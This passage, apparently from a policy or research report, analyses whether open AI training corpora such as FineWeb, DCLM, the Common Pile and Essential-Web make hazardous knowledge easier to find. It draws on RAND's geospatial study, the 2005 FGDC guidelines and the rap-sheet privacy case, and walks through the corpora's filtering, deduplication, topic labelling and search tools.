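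At first glance, the map specialists thought that 493 of the 629 datasets might help an attacker. They and the colleagues who had studied attacks then rated each dataset for usefulness. "High" meant that an attack could not go ahead without the information, and "medium" meant that the information might help but was not necessary. Next, the analysts rated uniqueness by asking how easily someone could get the same information elsewhere, whether from another dataset, a trade journal or a visit to the site. They combined the two ratings into a single rating for significance.

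| Rating | Usefulness to an attacker | Significance (usefulness and uniqueness combined) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 36 | 4 |
| Low | 205 | 66 |
| Very low or none | 388 | 559 |

Most of the data that looked dangerous no longer did once someone who understood attacks had examined it. Most of what remained was also available elsewhere. An offshore oil platform's position, for example, is on nautical charts because ships have to avoid it. Agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected all four datasets that RAND rated medium for significance. They had also withdrawn 35 others, none of which rated above low, so by this test about nine in ten of the withdrawals had little justification.

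These were expert judgements that RAND itself called rough, and the analysts could not access two of the four top-rated datasets, which were password-protected. RAND also declined to rule out that federal data gave attackers a special benefit.

RAND rated each dataset separately, which is a more serious limitation for the argument about corpora. The study excluded sensitive information that someone might create by integrating several sources, and RAND said its results did not rule out that an attacker could gain by combining information. However, about 40 per cent of the datasets with medium or low significance were analytic tools, which bring several sources together and let a user compare sites. Such tools might help someone choose a target, though RAND thought that simple analysis of other sources could reproduce most of them.

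RAND's third test was whether the security gained by restricting a dataset outweighed the loss to everyone who used it. RAND found that loss very hard to quantify, but the benefits of public access could be substantial. For instance, the EPA's public inventory of toxic chemicals had helped towns prepare for emergencies and prompted companies to cut their emissions.

### The 2005 guidelines

A year later the same three tests appeared in the Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005). The committee coordinates mapping data across the federal government. It said that it had considered RAND's analyses, but credited its decision-making approach to work that a council of state mapping officials had done in 2002. Its decision tree has 14 steps, which come down to these:

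1. Origin: an organisation that did not create the data follows any instructions that came with it. If there are none, it may presume that no restrictions apply.
2. Usefulness: the organisation asks whether the data would help someone choose a target or plan an attack.
3. Uniqueness: it asks whether the sensitive information is hard to observe and missing from open sources.
4. Balance: it asks whether the security costs of active release outweigh the benefits to society.
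5. Safeguards: if the answer to all three questions is yes, it first tries to change the data, for example by removing a field or lowering the resolution. It restricts access only if changing the data will not work. Either course requires legal authority.

If the answer on usefulness, uniqueness or balance is "no", the process ends and the data stays open. The Federal Geographic Data Committee warned organisations that security advisers tend to overestimate the risk and rarely consider how many other sources exist. It also pointed out that withholding works only if everyone who has similar information does the same. RAND had found that the US Geological Survey withdrew a dataset on drinking-water sources after 2001, while a few states went on publishing the same information.

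### Applying the reasoning to a training corpus

The guidelines and the rap-sheet decision lead to different results. Charles Medico's record would have failed the uniqueness test if an official had applied it entry by entry, because every public entry was on file in some courthouse or police station. The Supreme Court reached the opposite result by considering the compilation as a whole. The dispute about corpora depends on the same choice. If reviewers ask only whether each page is available elsewhere, they will favour release without considering what collecting the pages adds. It makes more sense to ask whether someone could get a comparable collection elsewhere, and how difficult that would be. This is the baseline question in the marginal-risk test for AI models.

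The legal ground of the rap-sheet case does not carry over. Disclosure would have harmed Medico whatever the reader did next, because the law protects privacy for its own sake. A pile of documents on a dangerous subject harms nobody until someone manages to use it. Practical obscurity is still a good description of how scattering can protect a subject, but it gives nobody a right to have hazardous knowledge stay scattered. (The personal details that crawlers pick up are another matter, and there the Court's reasoning applies fairly directly.)

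The benefits also differ. The Supreme Court could make a general rule because a private citizen's rap sheet had almost no value for the purpose FOIA serves. Open corpora are valuable for research, and nearly all of their text is harmless, so Blackmun's objection to deciding by category is stronger for corpora than for rap sheets.

RAND's tests also need to be applied to something smaller than a whole corpus. Its analysts could discuss 629 datasets individually, most of them about recognisable kinds of site. A general corpus has billions of documents on all subjects, so it is bound to contain something useful to an attacker, and almost none of its text is unique. Applying the two tests to the whole corpus therefore reveals very little. They become informative when applied to the documents on one subject that a user could extract with the labels or search tools supplied. The drop from 493 datasets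 to 36 suggests that people who understand the subject should do the rating, since a keyword filter or an overcautious generalist would probably flag far too much.

The largest difference is that the FBI and the EPA each controlled a national collection that nobody else had, so withholding it had some effect. A corpus publisher has no such monopoly, and copies of the corpus soon spread to other countries, where an American law that binds "covered persons" would not reach them. RAND found a milder form of this problem with topographic maps. So many companies had copied and resold them that withdrawing the federal originals would have achieved nothing. RAND expected restrictions to matter more for new and updated datasets, which is another reason to screen a corpus before its first release.

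Reading rooms are a poor model for limiting access to a corpus. A website that let people search the corpus without downloading it would allow lookup but not model training, which is the corpus's purpose. Access for approved researchers would fit better, but it would exclude many of the small groups that open release is meant to help. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's preference for changing data before restricting it is easier to adopt, since a publisher can hold back a small part and release the rest. However, the committee cautioned that visible changes to an image may draw attention to the sensitive spot, and an obvious gap in a corpus could do the same.

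In its guidelines, the committee treated derived data, which someone makes by combining or querying other datasets, as a special case, and told whoever makes it to put the result through the tests again. A curated corpus is derived data in this sense. Its publisher did not write the pages, and most of them come without security instructions, so under the guidelines' step on origin the publisher could otherwise presume that no restrictions apply. But the publisher is the originator of the topic labels, the quality scores and the search index.

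The 1999 ban on ranking chemical plants is the most useful precedent. Like those rankings, topic labels can be sensitive even when the material they sort is already known, and a publisher can release the text without them. How much protection withholding the labels would give depends on how easily others could recreate them. RAND thought simple analysis could replace most of the tools it examined, and anyone with the text and a decent classifier may be able to recreate a corpus's labels.

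## FineWeb, DCLM and the Common Pile: what processing does to public text

When Congress banned the plant rankings, it evidently thought that the arrangement of public text could be dangerous in itself. If so, it matters what corpus builders do to the pages they collect. FineWeb and DCLM are good cases to examine because their makers published the software and how much text remained after each stage. Both start from Common Crawl and keep a small part of it. Some steps make technical documents easier to find, some delete them, and a single step can do both.

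### Two pipelines in figures

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, each from one crawl of the web. The first version held 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb's dataset card now gives more than 18.5 trillion, as does *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a study of how to mix training data. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as educational.

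DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) is both a contest and a corpus. Entrants choose training text from a common pool, train models of a fixed design on it and compare the results. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe the pool in *DataComp-LM*. They built it by extracting the text of everything in Common Crawl from before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They then selected DCLM-Baseline from that pool, and the Deep Ignorance project later ran a filter for hazardous biology over text from DCLM-Baseline.

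| Stage | FineWeb: tokens left | DCLM: share of documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 96 crawls | 100% (240 trillion tokens) |
| Language, address and basic quality filters | 36 trillion | 19.9% |
| Deduplication | 20 trillion | 13.7% |
| Further rules about form | 15 trillion | no such stage |
| Quality classifier | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.4% (3.8 trillion tokens) |

Deduplication removed about 44 per cent of FineWeb's remaining tokens and 31 per cent of DCLM's remaining documents. The classifiers each removed roughly nine tenths of their input.

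### Extraction, rules and blocklists

Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but both teams extracted their own text from the original HTML because the supplied version keeps too many menus and footers. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report compares the two methods on one crawl from 2019. The supplied text came to about 254 billion tokens and the team's own extraction to about 200 billion, and a model trained on the smaller set performed better. Clean text is also easier for a person to search and read. But extraction discards pictures and page layout, which can be a serious loss for technical subjects. For example, a page that explains a beehive with a labelled diagram loses the diagram.

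The language filter removes the most documents. Shankar, a senior author of DCLM, estimates in the lecture *Dataset Design for Large Language Models* that it removed about 55 per cent of the pool's documents because they were not in English. FineWeb also keeps only English, though Hugging Face covers other languages in FineWeb2. The thread on a Slovenian beekeeping forum is therefore missing from both FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, regardless of the quality of its advice.

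The next step filters pages by their form. Penedo and colleagues took more than fifty measurements of good and bad web text, derived 16 candidate rules from them, tested each by training small models, and kept three. These rules drop a page if no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22 per cent of tokens from the test crawl.

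Most pages that fit those descriptions are presumably navigation and shopping lists, but parts lists, tables of measurements and computer code fit them too. Another rule, which Hugging Face borrowed from Google's C4 corpus, drops any page containing a curly bracket. It removed only 2.8 per cent of tokens in testing, but Hugging Face later acknowledged that it had removed many pages with code from FineWeb. Since cyber weapons are one of the main concerns about hazardous knowledge, losing these pages reduces access to such knowledge, though nobody intended the rule as a safeguard.

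The blocklists used to filter these corpora cover only a few kinds of content. FineWeb's list of web addresses removes adult sites, and DCLM's removes adult and malicious ones. C4 went further and discarded any page containing a word from a list of bad words. A publisher could add a weapons list at the same point in the pipeline with little extra work, but matching single words doesn't distinguish a manual from a news report or a history lesson.

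### Deduplication

FineWeb's deduplication software, MinHash, compares documents by their overlapping five-word sequences. It computes 112 numerical fingerprints for each document, arranges them in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as copies if all eight fingerprints match in any one group. If *s* is the similarity of two documents (the shared fraction of all the sequences they contain between them), the chance that the software treats them as copies is

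1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

That is 56 per cent for a similarity of 0.7, 92 per cent for 0.8 and 98.8 per cent for 0.85. The software keeps one document at random from each cluster of copies.

Suppose a crawl holds 999 copies of a popular article on swarming and one copy of a county leaflet. Deduplication raises the leaflet's share from one document in a thousand to one in two, so anyone reading through the collection finds much less repetition. The number of different documents hardly changes. It can fall a little because deduplication treats a revised edition that overlaps heavily with the original as a copy, and keeps either the corrected version or the old one at random.

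So deduplication should make rare documents more prominent, but Hugging Face found that these tended to be of lower quality. Its team first deduplicated all 96 snapshots against one another, which left only 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest crawls. To their surprise, a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained on the text before deduplication. They then examined a crawl from 2013 and found that the tenth they had kept had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and broken formatting than the nine tenths they had removed.

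Much of the web text that exists in only one copy is junk, so removing duplicates raises the share of junk as well as the leaflet's share. Good documents tend to get copied. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, a 2025 study that Shankar cites, likewise found that documents with many duplicates were often of higher quality.

Hugging Face chose to deduplicate each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb dozens of times. The gap between 20 trillion and 4 trillion tokens suggests that about four fifths of the text at that stage repeated text from another crawl.

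DCLM has the same problem for a different reason. Li and colleagues removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of word sequences already seen. It removes repeated paragraphs as well as whole documents, so it can leave documents incomplete. A beekeeping leaflet, for example, may lose its standard recipe for feeding bees sugar syrup if the recipe has appeared earlier. To save time and memory, the team also split the corpus into 100 parts and processed each separately, which let copies in different parts survive. The paper on Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia corpus, later found that about 80 per cent of DCLM-Baseline consisted of near-duplicates and that only about 1 trillion of its 3.8 trillion tokens were unique. Shankar says the DCLM team did not know this when it wrote its paper.

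Someone browsing either corpus for rare documents would still have to get past many copies of common ones. Someone who has already narrowed the search to a few thousand documents on one subject can remove the duplicates on an ordinary computer in very little time.

### Ranking for quality

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to score 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The team then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these scores and ran it over all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of high-end processor time (about $12,000 at Ai2's rate of two dollars an hour). FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages that scored 3 or more. On pages held back for testing, the small model reached an F1 score of 82 per cent against Llama's scores. F1 combines the share of selected pages that belong in the selection with the share of suitable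 pages that the model finds, so FineWeb-Edu misses a fair number of pages that Llama would have scored 3 or more.

The instructions to Llama matter for hazardous knowledge because they could affect how much specialist material stays in the corpus. Hugging Face noticed that models tended to favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers, so it told Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Penedo and colleagues then tested how well models trained on each corpus could predict different kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while the FineWeb model did better on general web text and social media. Despite the focus on school-level knowledge, the filtering seems to have raised the share of academic-sounding prose, probably because it removed so much text that was less academic.

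DCLM's classifier is simpler and uses only single words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it to tell 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web documents. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by AI models, and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM-Baseline keeps the tenth of documents that the classifier scores highest. Models trained on that selection scored 41.0 on the team's main set of benchmarks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Shankar admits that nobody really knows why the OpenHermes and Reddit examples worked better.

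The classifier doesn't measure how useful a document is to a reader, although its preference for text that resembles answers to questions should help novices, who need explanation more than experts do. Sixteen authors labelled about 500 documents by hand, and the classifiers that agreed with them more often did not produce better training data. In Shankar's examples, the classifier kept a rather empty essay on the pros and cons of buying a travel book and rejected a page of antique fishing lures with their makers, dates and dimensions. A collector would want the rejected page, and the classifier may also reject pages that people looking for specific technical details on other subjects would want.

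The effect on a particular subject depends on two rates. Suppose that a pool of a billion documents contains 10,000 on beekeeping, and that a filter keeps 10 per cent of all documents but 60 per cent of those on beekeeping. Afterwards there are 6,000 beekeeping documents among 100 million. Their share has risen sixfold, from one in 100,000 to about one in 16,700, and a person scanning the corpus has only a tenth as much text to get through. But 4,000 documents have gone. In general:

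change in share = (rate kept on the subject) ÷ (rate kept overall)

The filter clearly helps someone who wants a few good explanations, but someone who wants every document loses 40 per cent of them. If the filter favours smooth prose, the removed documents will include many of the lists, logs and tables.

The 60 per cent is invented, and the published studies give no good way to replace it with a measured figure for a small subject. Penedo and colleagues compared the largest topics in samples of 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. They found more education, history and politics in FineWeb-Edu, and less business, entertainment and travel. A subject with one page in 100,000 would probably not appear in such a sample. A publisher would have to count the documents on a hazardous subject before and after filtering to know what its classifier did to that subject.

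Ranking also makes training more efficient, because a model can learn more per dollar from a small, well-chosen collection. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, after 38 billion tokens, while training on the next-best public corpus took about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so neither model had learned much. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that training on DCLM-Baseline for up to ten passes works better than a single pass through a much larger and less filtered set. Small, well-chosen collections may well have the same advantage within one subject.

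Filters may not keep favouring school-level text. For its PDF collection, Hugging Face tried a second scoring scheme that gave the highest marks to expert knowledge, and found it little better than no filter. The team suggests this may be because none of its benchmarks tested graduate-level or expert knowledge. If so, publishers that switch to harder benchmarks will have a reason to favour specialist text, and the protection that a grade-school filter accidentally provides will disappear.

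### Text that was not on a web page

It is fair to say that FineWeb and DCLM repackage public text, because they select and clean text that Common Crawl already held and add almost nothing to it. It is harder to argue that corpora only repackage public text when they convert scans and audio into text.

The Common Pile draws on 30 sources. Several are collections of old books that libraries scanned and converted to text with optical character recognition (OCR), including American books from before 1929, the Library of Congress's digitised books and a natural history library. Anyone could already search many of these online, one library at a time, so the Common Pile's contribution is to combine them. Old books are still useful for some subjects, such as beekeeping, where a manual from 1910 is still worth reading.

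The videos are a stronger case. EleutherAI and its partners chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original speech under an open licence, then used speech-recognition software to transcribe 1.1 million of their videos, totalling 470,000 hours. YouTube offers automatic captions for many videos, but it does not let people search the spoken words of all of them in bulk. Before transcription, hardly anyone could have found a remark forty minutes into a lecture, even though it was public. However, the novices in the laboratory trial valued YouTube because they could watch someone work, which a transcript does not show.

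PDFs matter more for technical knowledge because they are the usual format for reports, government papers and manuals. Hugging Face's FinePDFs began with 1.3 billion complete PDFs from Common Crawl. The crawler had cut off many others at one megabyte, a limit that rose to five megabytes only in April 2025. In one crawl from early 2023, truncation affected about 2 per cent of HTML pages but 25.6 per cent of PDFs. The team downloaded the truncated PDFs again from their original addresses and obtained 137 million usable files, 826 terabytes in all. FinePDFs therefore adds text missing from Common Crawl as well as reformatting what was already there.

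Many PDFs also contain only images of pages, with no text. When the team labelled 1,620 files by hand, 144 of the 1,388 complete files needed OCR (about 10 per cent), as did 83 of the 232 that Common Crawl had cut off (36 per cent). Large files are more often scans. For the scans, Hugging Face used a model that converts page images to text. Google has run OCR on scanned PDFs for years, so a search engine may already find such a document, but it won't supply the text of millions of them.

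Ai2 built its own PDF collection for Dolma 3, the corpus that Ettinger and colleagues used to train Olmo 3. The software it used to process the PDFs, described in *olmOCR* (2025), also relies on a model that reads images. According to Hugging Face, Ai2 did not take these PDFs from Common Crawl, so that free archive is the wrong baseline for this part of Dolma 3. Someone who wanted to rebuild it would first have to find and download the papers.

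Conversion also loses material, often the parts that a technician would want. The software that Hugging Face used for ordinary PDFs frequently broke tables, misaligning columns or dropping headings. Removing every table gave better benchmark results, but the team suspected this was partly because so few of the test tasks involved tables, so it kept them and tried to clean up the damaged ones. It also removed most loose labels from charts. The OCR model sometimes produced fluent, invented paragraphs for pages that were blank or held only a picture. This happened on about 0.1 per cent of pages, and Hugging Face deleted those it could recognise by their opening words. It warns that such models can also produce made-up names and tables that are hard to detect, and a reader couldn't identify them without another copy of the document.

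### Deleted and paywalled pages

A corpus also preserves text that is no longer on the web. When Hugging Face tried to download the truncated PDFs again, just over half of the addresses responded, and only 45 per cent yielded a real PDF. The rate was lower for older crawls. These were mostly large files, and some requests may have failed for reasons other than the file being gone, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to ordinary pages. The Pew Research Center studied ordinary pages in 2023 by testing nearly a million addresses from Common Crawl's archives. It found that 38 per cent of the pages that had existed in 2013 were no longer accessible, as were 8 per cent of those from 2023.

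FineWeb's snapshots go back to 2013, so much of its text has probably left the live web. Most of those pages disappeared because someone stopped paying for a website. A few will have been removed because an owner or an agency decided they were dangerous, and the pipelines do not distinguish these from the rest. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine also keeps many pages that are no longer online, but a visitor normally needs to know the address. A corpus can be searched by content, which makes it more useful to someone who has never heard of the document.

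Site owners who decide to block AI crawlers have a similar problem, because blocking keeps a site out of later crawls but doesn't remove its text from corpora built on earlier ones. EleutherAI and its partners cite research showing that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023.

In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archive holds large numbers of articles that news publishers had put behind paywalls. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor's browser and rely on a script to hide it from people who haven't subscribed. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the script, so it stores the full article. Text extraction then discards the script, leaving the article as ordinary text.

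Whether a corpus contains only public text therefore depends on what "public" means. These articles are public in the sense that a server sent them to a crawler without asking for a password, but not in the sense that an ordinary person with a browser could read them for free. The difference probably matters more for copyright than for weapons, because scientific publishers usually don't send the full text of a paper until the reader logs in, so a crawler can't collect it. Still, the argument that the text was already public may not cover every page in the crawl.

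### Storing and scanning a corpus

How much these corpora help a person depends on whether they can download and store the files. The first version of FineWeb takes up 44 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. FineWeb-Edu should need about 4 terabytes, based on its share of the tokens. DCLM's pool takes up 370 terabytes compressed. The figure for Common Crawl's whole archive comes from Baack (2024). The times below assume a continuous download at one gigabit per second, a speed many homes can now buy.

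| Collection | Size in terabytes | Time to download |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | about 4 | about 9 hours |
| FineWeb, first version | 44 | 4 days |
| DCLM's pool | 370 | 34 days |
| Common Crawl's whole archive | more than 9,500 | more than 2 years |

A researcher with a budget would rent computers in the Amazon data centres that store the raw archive and process it there instead of downloading it. Even so, Hugging Face describes text extraction as one of the most costly steps in its pipeline, and anyone who starts from FineWeb or DCLM's pool skips it. They also avoid repeating the experiments to find out which steps worked, on which Penedo and colleagues spent an estimated 80,000 hours of high-end processor time, or around $160,000 at two dollars an hour.

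Scanning takes little compute by comparison. Shankar estimates that a simple classifier like DCLM's can process about a million documents a second on ordinary processors. At that rate, scanning the roughly 3 billion documents in DCLM-Baseline would take less than an hour, and the 200 billion in the pool a little over two days, though reading the files from disk would add time. The user also has to know what to scan for. A search for "bees" also returns novels and pages about spelling contests and sports teams, and it might miss a good leaflet on colonies and frames that never uses the word. A classifier works better but needs training examples, and someone new to a subject may not recognise good ones. Neither FineWeb nor DCLM-Baseline comes with topic labels that would solve this, although Monson has since added them to a small part of FineWeb-Edu.

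A small sample of a corpus is no substitute for the whole. *Repetition Mismatch* uses a FineWeb sample of about 10 billion tokens, which would fit on a phone but contains only about one in every 1,850 of FineWeb's tokens. If FineWeb contained 2,000 documents on beekeeping, the sample would probably include one of them.

DCLM's unfiltered pool may be more useful than the curated corpora to someone who wants everything on a subject. It is in plain text and still contains the other languages, the lists and the low-scoring pages, so it would include all 4,000 beekeeping documents that the filter deleted in the earlier example. However, it needs about eight times as much storage as FineWeb and contains far more rubbish to sort through. Reviewers who focused on the most heavily curated release could therefore miss the one with the widest coverage.

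A search engine requires no storage or programming from the user, and it covers pages published the same day. Searching a corpus on the user's own drives avoids short result lists and query logs, but the corpus contains nothing published after its last crawl, and somebody has to write the search software.

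## Essential-Web: topic labels and search over a whole corpus

Users of FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline have to identify the subject of each document themselves. In June 2025 Essential AI, a San Francisco company, released *Essential-Web v1.0*, a corpus of 23.6 billion English web documents (24 trillion tokens), each labeled by subject, format, difficulty and quality (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025).

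Essential AI took the 89 crawls in DCLM's pool, added 12 from 2023 and 2024, and kept 9.5 per cent of the 248.4 billion documents. DCLM-Baseline kept only 1.4 per cent of its pool. Most of the difference comes from the quality classifier, which the DCLM team used to discard documents. Essential AI stored the classifier's score beside each document, so users can set their own threshold or ignore it. Someone who wants every document on a subject therefore loses far fewer of them than with DCLM-Baseline. The only rule aimed at offensive content drops pages with more than ten words from a list of obscenities, and it exempts pages that look like mathematics or code.

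### Twelve labels for each document

Three of the twelve categories give a document's subject at increasing levels of detail. They come from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain scheme compatible with the Dewey numbers used in libraries. It has ten broad classes, up to a hundred divisions and up to a thousand narrower subjects. For example, 638 in Dewey's scheme is the rearing of insects, mainly bees.

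| What the labels describe | Categories | Labels a beekeeping guide might get |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Three nested levels | Technology; agriculture; insect rearing |
| Kind of knowledge | Knowledge domain, cognitive process | Procedural; apply |
| Format | Two lists of document types | Educational; tutorial |
| Content quality | Reasoning depth, technical correctness, education level | Basic reasoning; highly correct; general audience |
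| Extraction faults | Leftover web code, missing content | None; missing images |

A document that fits two labels in a category can have both. Users can combine labels in a short database query, for instance to find tutorials on rearing insects that are technically correct and need no specialist background. A web search engine can find pages that match those words, but it has no filter for correctness or for the education a reader needs. These labels matter for hazardous knowledge because a novice gains more from a few clear, accurate guides than from thousands of pages that only mention a subject.

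The whole corpus takes up 75.3 terabytes, according to the file listing for Essential AI's *essential-web-v1.0*, so downloading it would take about a week at one gigabit per second. Few users need to download it all. The dataset card for Essential AI's *Essential-Web* explains how to load only chosen columns, such as the labels, and how to stream documents without storing them all. Essential AI also released a trillion-token sample divided by second-level subject. Each record includes the page's original web address and crawl date. Amazon hosts another copy, Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0*, which anyone can download without an account. Its listing gives the update frequency as "Not updated", and the newest crawl is from September 2024.

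### How the labelling worked

Labelling every document with a large language model would have been very expensive, so Hojel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to label only 104.6 million documents. They then trained EAI-Distill-0.5b, a model with half a billion parameters, to reproduce those labels. The small model needs no written instructions and outputs a string of codes averaging about 51 tokens, compared with 791 for the large model's output. On one processor it labels about 70 documents a second, fifty times as many as the large model.

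Labelling the corpus took 512 processors about a week, or roughly 90,000 processor-hours, which would cost $180,000 at two dollars an hour. To save time, the model labelled any document longer than 30,000 characters using only the beginning, a random part of the middle and the end, so the labels could easily miss a chapter on bees in a long farming manual.

The team checked the labels against those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. It counted two sets of labels as agreeing if they had any label in common, then corrected for chance with a version of Cohen's kappa:

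κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The small model averaged 0.71 and the large one 0.74. For subject labels, the small model scored 0.88 at the broadest level, 0.81 at the second and 0.63 at the third. The labels are therefore least reliable at the third level, where someone would look for a narrow subject.

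These figures measure agreement between AI models, which could make the same mistakes. Hojel and colleagues also had six people label 1,150 documents in four of the categories. Kappas between pairs of people were only 0.38 to 0.54, and each person agreed more with the models than with the other people. The team takes this as a reason to use models as the reference. These results also suggest that some of the categories are vague, and they don't show that a page marked "highly correct" is correct.

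### Subject corpora from a few lines of code

To test the labels, Hojel and colleagues used them to filter documents into corpora for mathematics, programming, medicine and science in general. The main mathematics filter selected 19.8 million documents with the right subject code, a suitable document type, some sign of reasoning and a high mark for correctness. The team then continued training a partly trained model of 2.3 billion parameters on 80 billion more tokens from each corpus and compared the results with those from existing datasets.

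On grade-school mathematics problems, the model trained on the filtered corpus got 21.3 per cent right, compared with 26.4 per cent for FineMath, the best specialist dataset of unaltered web pages, and 4.8 per cent for DCLM-Baseline. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, a model trained on text selected with the labels and DCLM's quality score got 47.0 per cent, against 27.7 for a specialist dataset, though tests of writing code showed no clear difference. On science questions, text selected the same way gave 34.5 per cent, against 27.7 for DCLM-Baseline and 29.1 for the filter without the quality score. Guessing gives about 25 per cent on such questions, so these small models still knew little. Even so, the results show that someone with no classifier for a subject can assemble text on it that is about as useful for training as a specialist team's collection.

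Hojel and colleagues say that training a good subject classifier takes "weeks to months", because builders must gather examples, run the classifier, inspect what it finds and train it again. With their labels, they say, the work takes "hours to days". In their example, a researcher who wants a chemistry corpus writes the query in under 15 minutes. These are estimates, and the paper reports no timed comparison, but it does compare how selectively each method finds pages. In one sample, the large model's mathematics label covered 0.5 per cent of documents and included 98.0 per cent of the pages from 42 hand-picked mathematics sites. A simple word-based classifier had to select 47.9 per cent of the sample to find as many.

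The comparison makes the labels look somewhat better than they are. Hojel and colleagues call their classifiers simple baselines and say that they left out techniques specialist teams use to improve such classifiers. Pages from sites devoted to mathematics are also easier to recognise than a useful post in a general forum. On a fresh sample, the small model did almost as well as the large one, finding 97.6 per cent of such pages. Mathematics is a broad subject, though, and the team did not run this test on a narrow one.

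Hojel and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the whole corpus cost much more than preparing any one of the specialist datasets, but they expect the expense to be worthwhile because many people will reuse the result. This supports the aggregation argument.

In a paragraph on broader impact, the Essential-Web paper says that structured data turns corpus curation into "a search problem that anyone can solve". It presents this as a benefit and expresses the hope that others will refine and audit the collection. It doesn't discuss whether someone might search the collection for a harmful purpose. Essential AI's dataset card lists five intended uses and no discouraged ones.

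### Ten thousand documents among a billion

Labels help most when a subject is rare. Suppose that a corpus of a billion documents contains 10,000 on beekeeping. A classifier with 90 per cent recall would find 9,000 of them. If it also had a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it selects one irrelevant document in a thousand, it would wrongly select about a million others.

Now suppose the user first keeps only documents with a suitable subject label, which leaves 10 million documents, including 9,000 of the relevant ones. The classifier then finds 90 per cent of those 9,000 and wrongly selects 0.1 per cent of the rest.

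| Method | Relevant documents returned | Irrelevant documents returned | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Labels, then classifier | 8,100 | about 10,000 | 45% |

Filtering by the labels removes 99 per cent of the bad documents, but also 900 good ones. At half a minute per document, it cuts the time needed to read everything from about four years of full-time work to about four weeks.

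The calculation assumes that the labels and the classifier make their errors independently, so that the classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate among the labelled documents as in the whole corpus. Its false-positive rate is probably higher among the labelled documents, because documents with an agricultural label resemble beekeeping documents more than average web pages do. If the rate in that pool were 1 per cent, the classifier would return about 100,000 irrelevant documents, and the relevant share would fall to 7.5 per cent. In the extreme case, all million false positives would carry the label, and restricting the search to labelled documents would lose relevant documents without removing any false positives. Recall could be better than assumed, since pages that are easy for the labelling model to identify are probably easy for the classifier too.

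Filtering by a second-level label could realistically reduce a billion documents to 10 million, because each of a hundred divisions would contain 1% of the documents on average. A third-level label would reduce the set by another factor of ten, but the lower agreement at that level suggests that it would also miss more of the relevant documents.

### Other topic labels and full-text search

Essential AI borrowed one of its lists of document types from WebOrganizer, a labelling system by researchers at Princeton, Ai2, Berkeley and the University of Washington. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations. With these labels, a user can gather all the tutorials or all the forum discussions within a topic, which a search engine can't do. The topics are broad so that people can grasp what a corpus contains. Agriculture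 shares a topic with manufacturing, mining and utilities, so beekeeping might belong there or under home and hobbies.

Ai2's Dolma 3 uses WebOrganizer's 24 topics but not its formats. Ettinger and colleagues divided each topic into 20 quality grades, producing 480 subsets averaging about 20 million documents. A user can therefore start with the best-rated twentieth of a topic, which a search engine does not offer. But the grades come from a classifier that rates text as training data, so they are an uncertain guide to what a beekeeper, for example, would find useful.

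Other tools need no labels because they search the text itself. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent in the list, so the software can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. Their positions in the list give the exact number of occurrences.

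Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens and opened them to the public through a website. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The software can also retrieve documents containing a phrase or combination of phrases. A web search engine gives at best a rough count and a selection of pages, so its users can't tell how much they have missed.

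The index is several times as large as the text, which makes the method expensive for a whole crawl. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index 44 per cent the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including DCLM-Baseline and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, in 50 days on one large machine. They estimate that 1,500 such machines could index all of Common Crawl in 19 hours. Their website lets anyone search the collection for an exact phrase, usually within seconds, without downloading a corpus or writing software.

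Xu and colleagues demonstrated the tool by checking whether test questions had leaked into web crawls, and found that up to 40 per cent of the questions in one well-known reading test had. They also suggest using it to build datasets for particular tasks and to find sensitive text for removal, both of which would begin with the same search.

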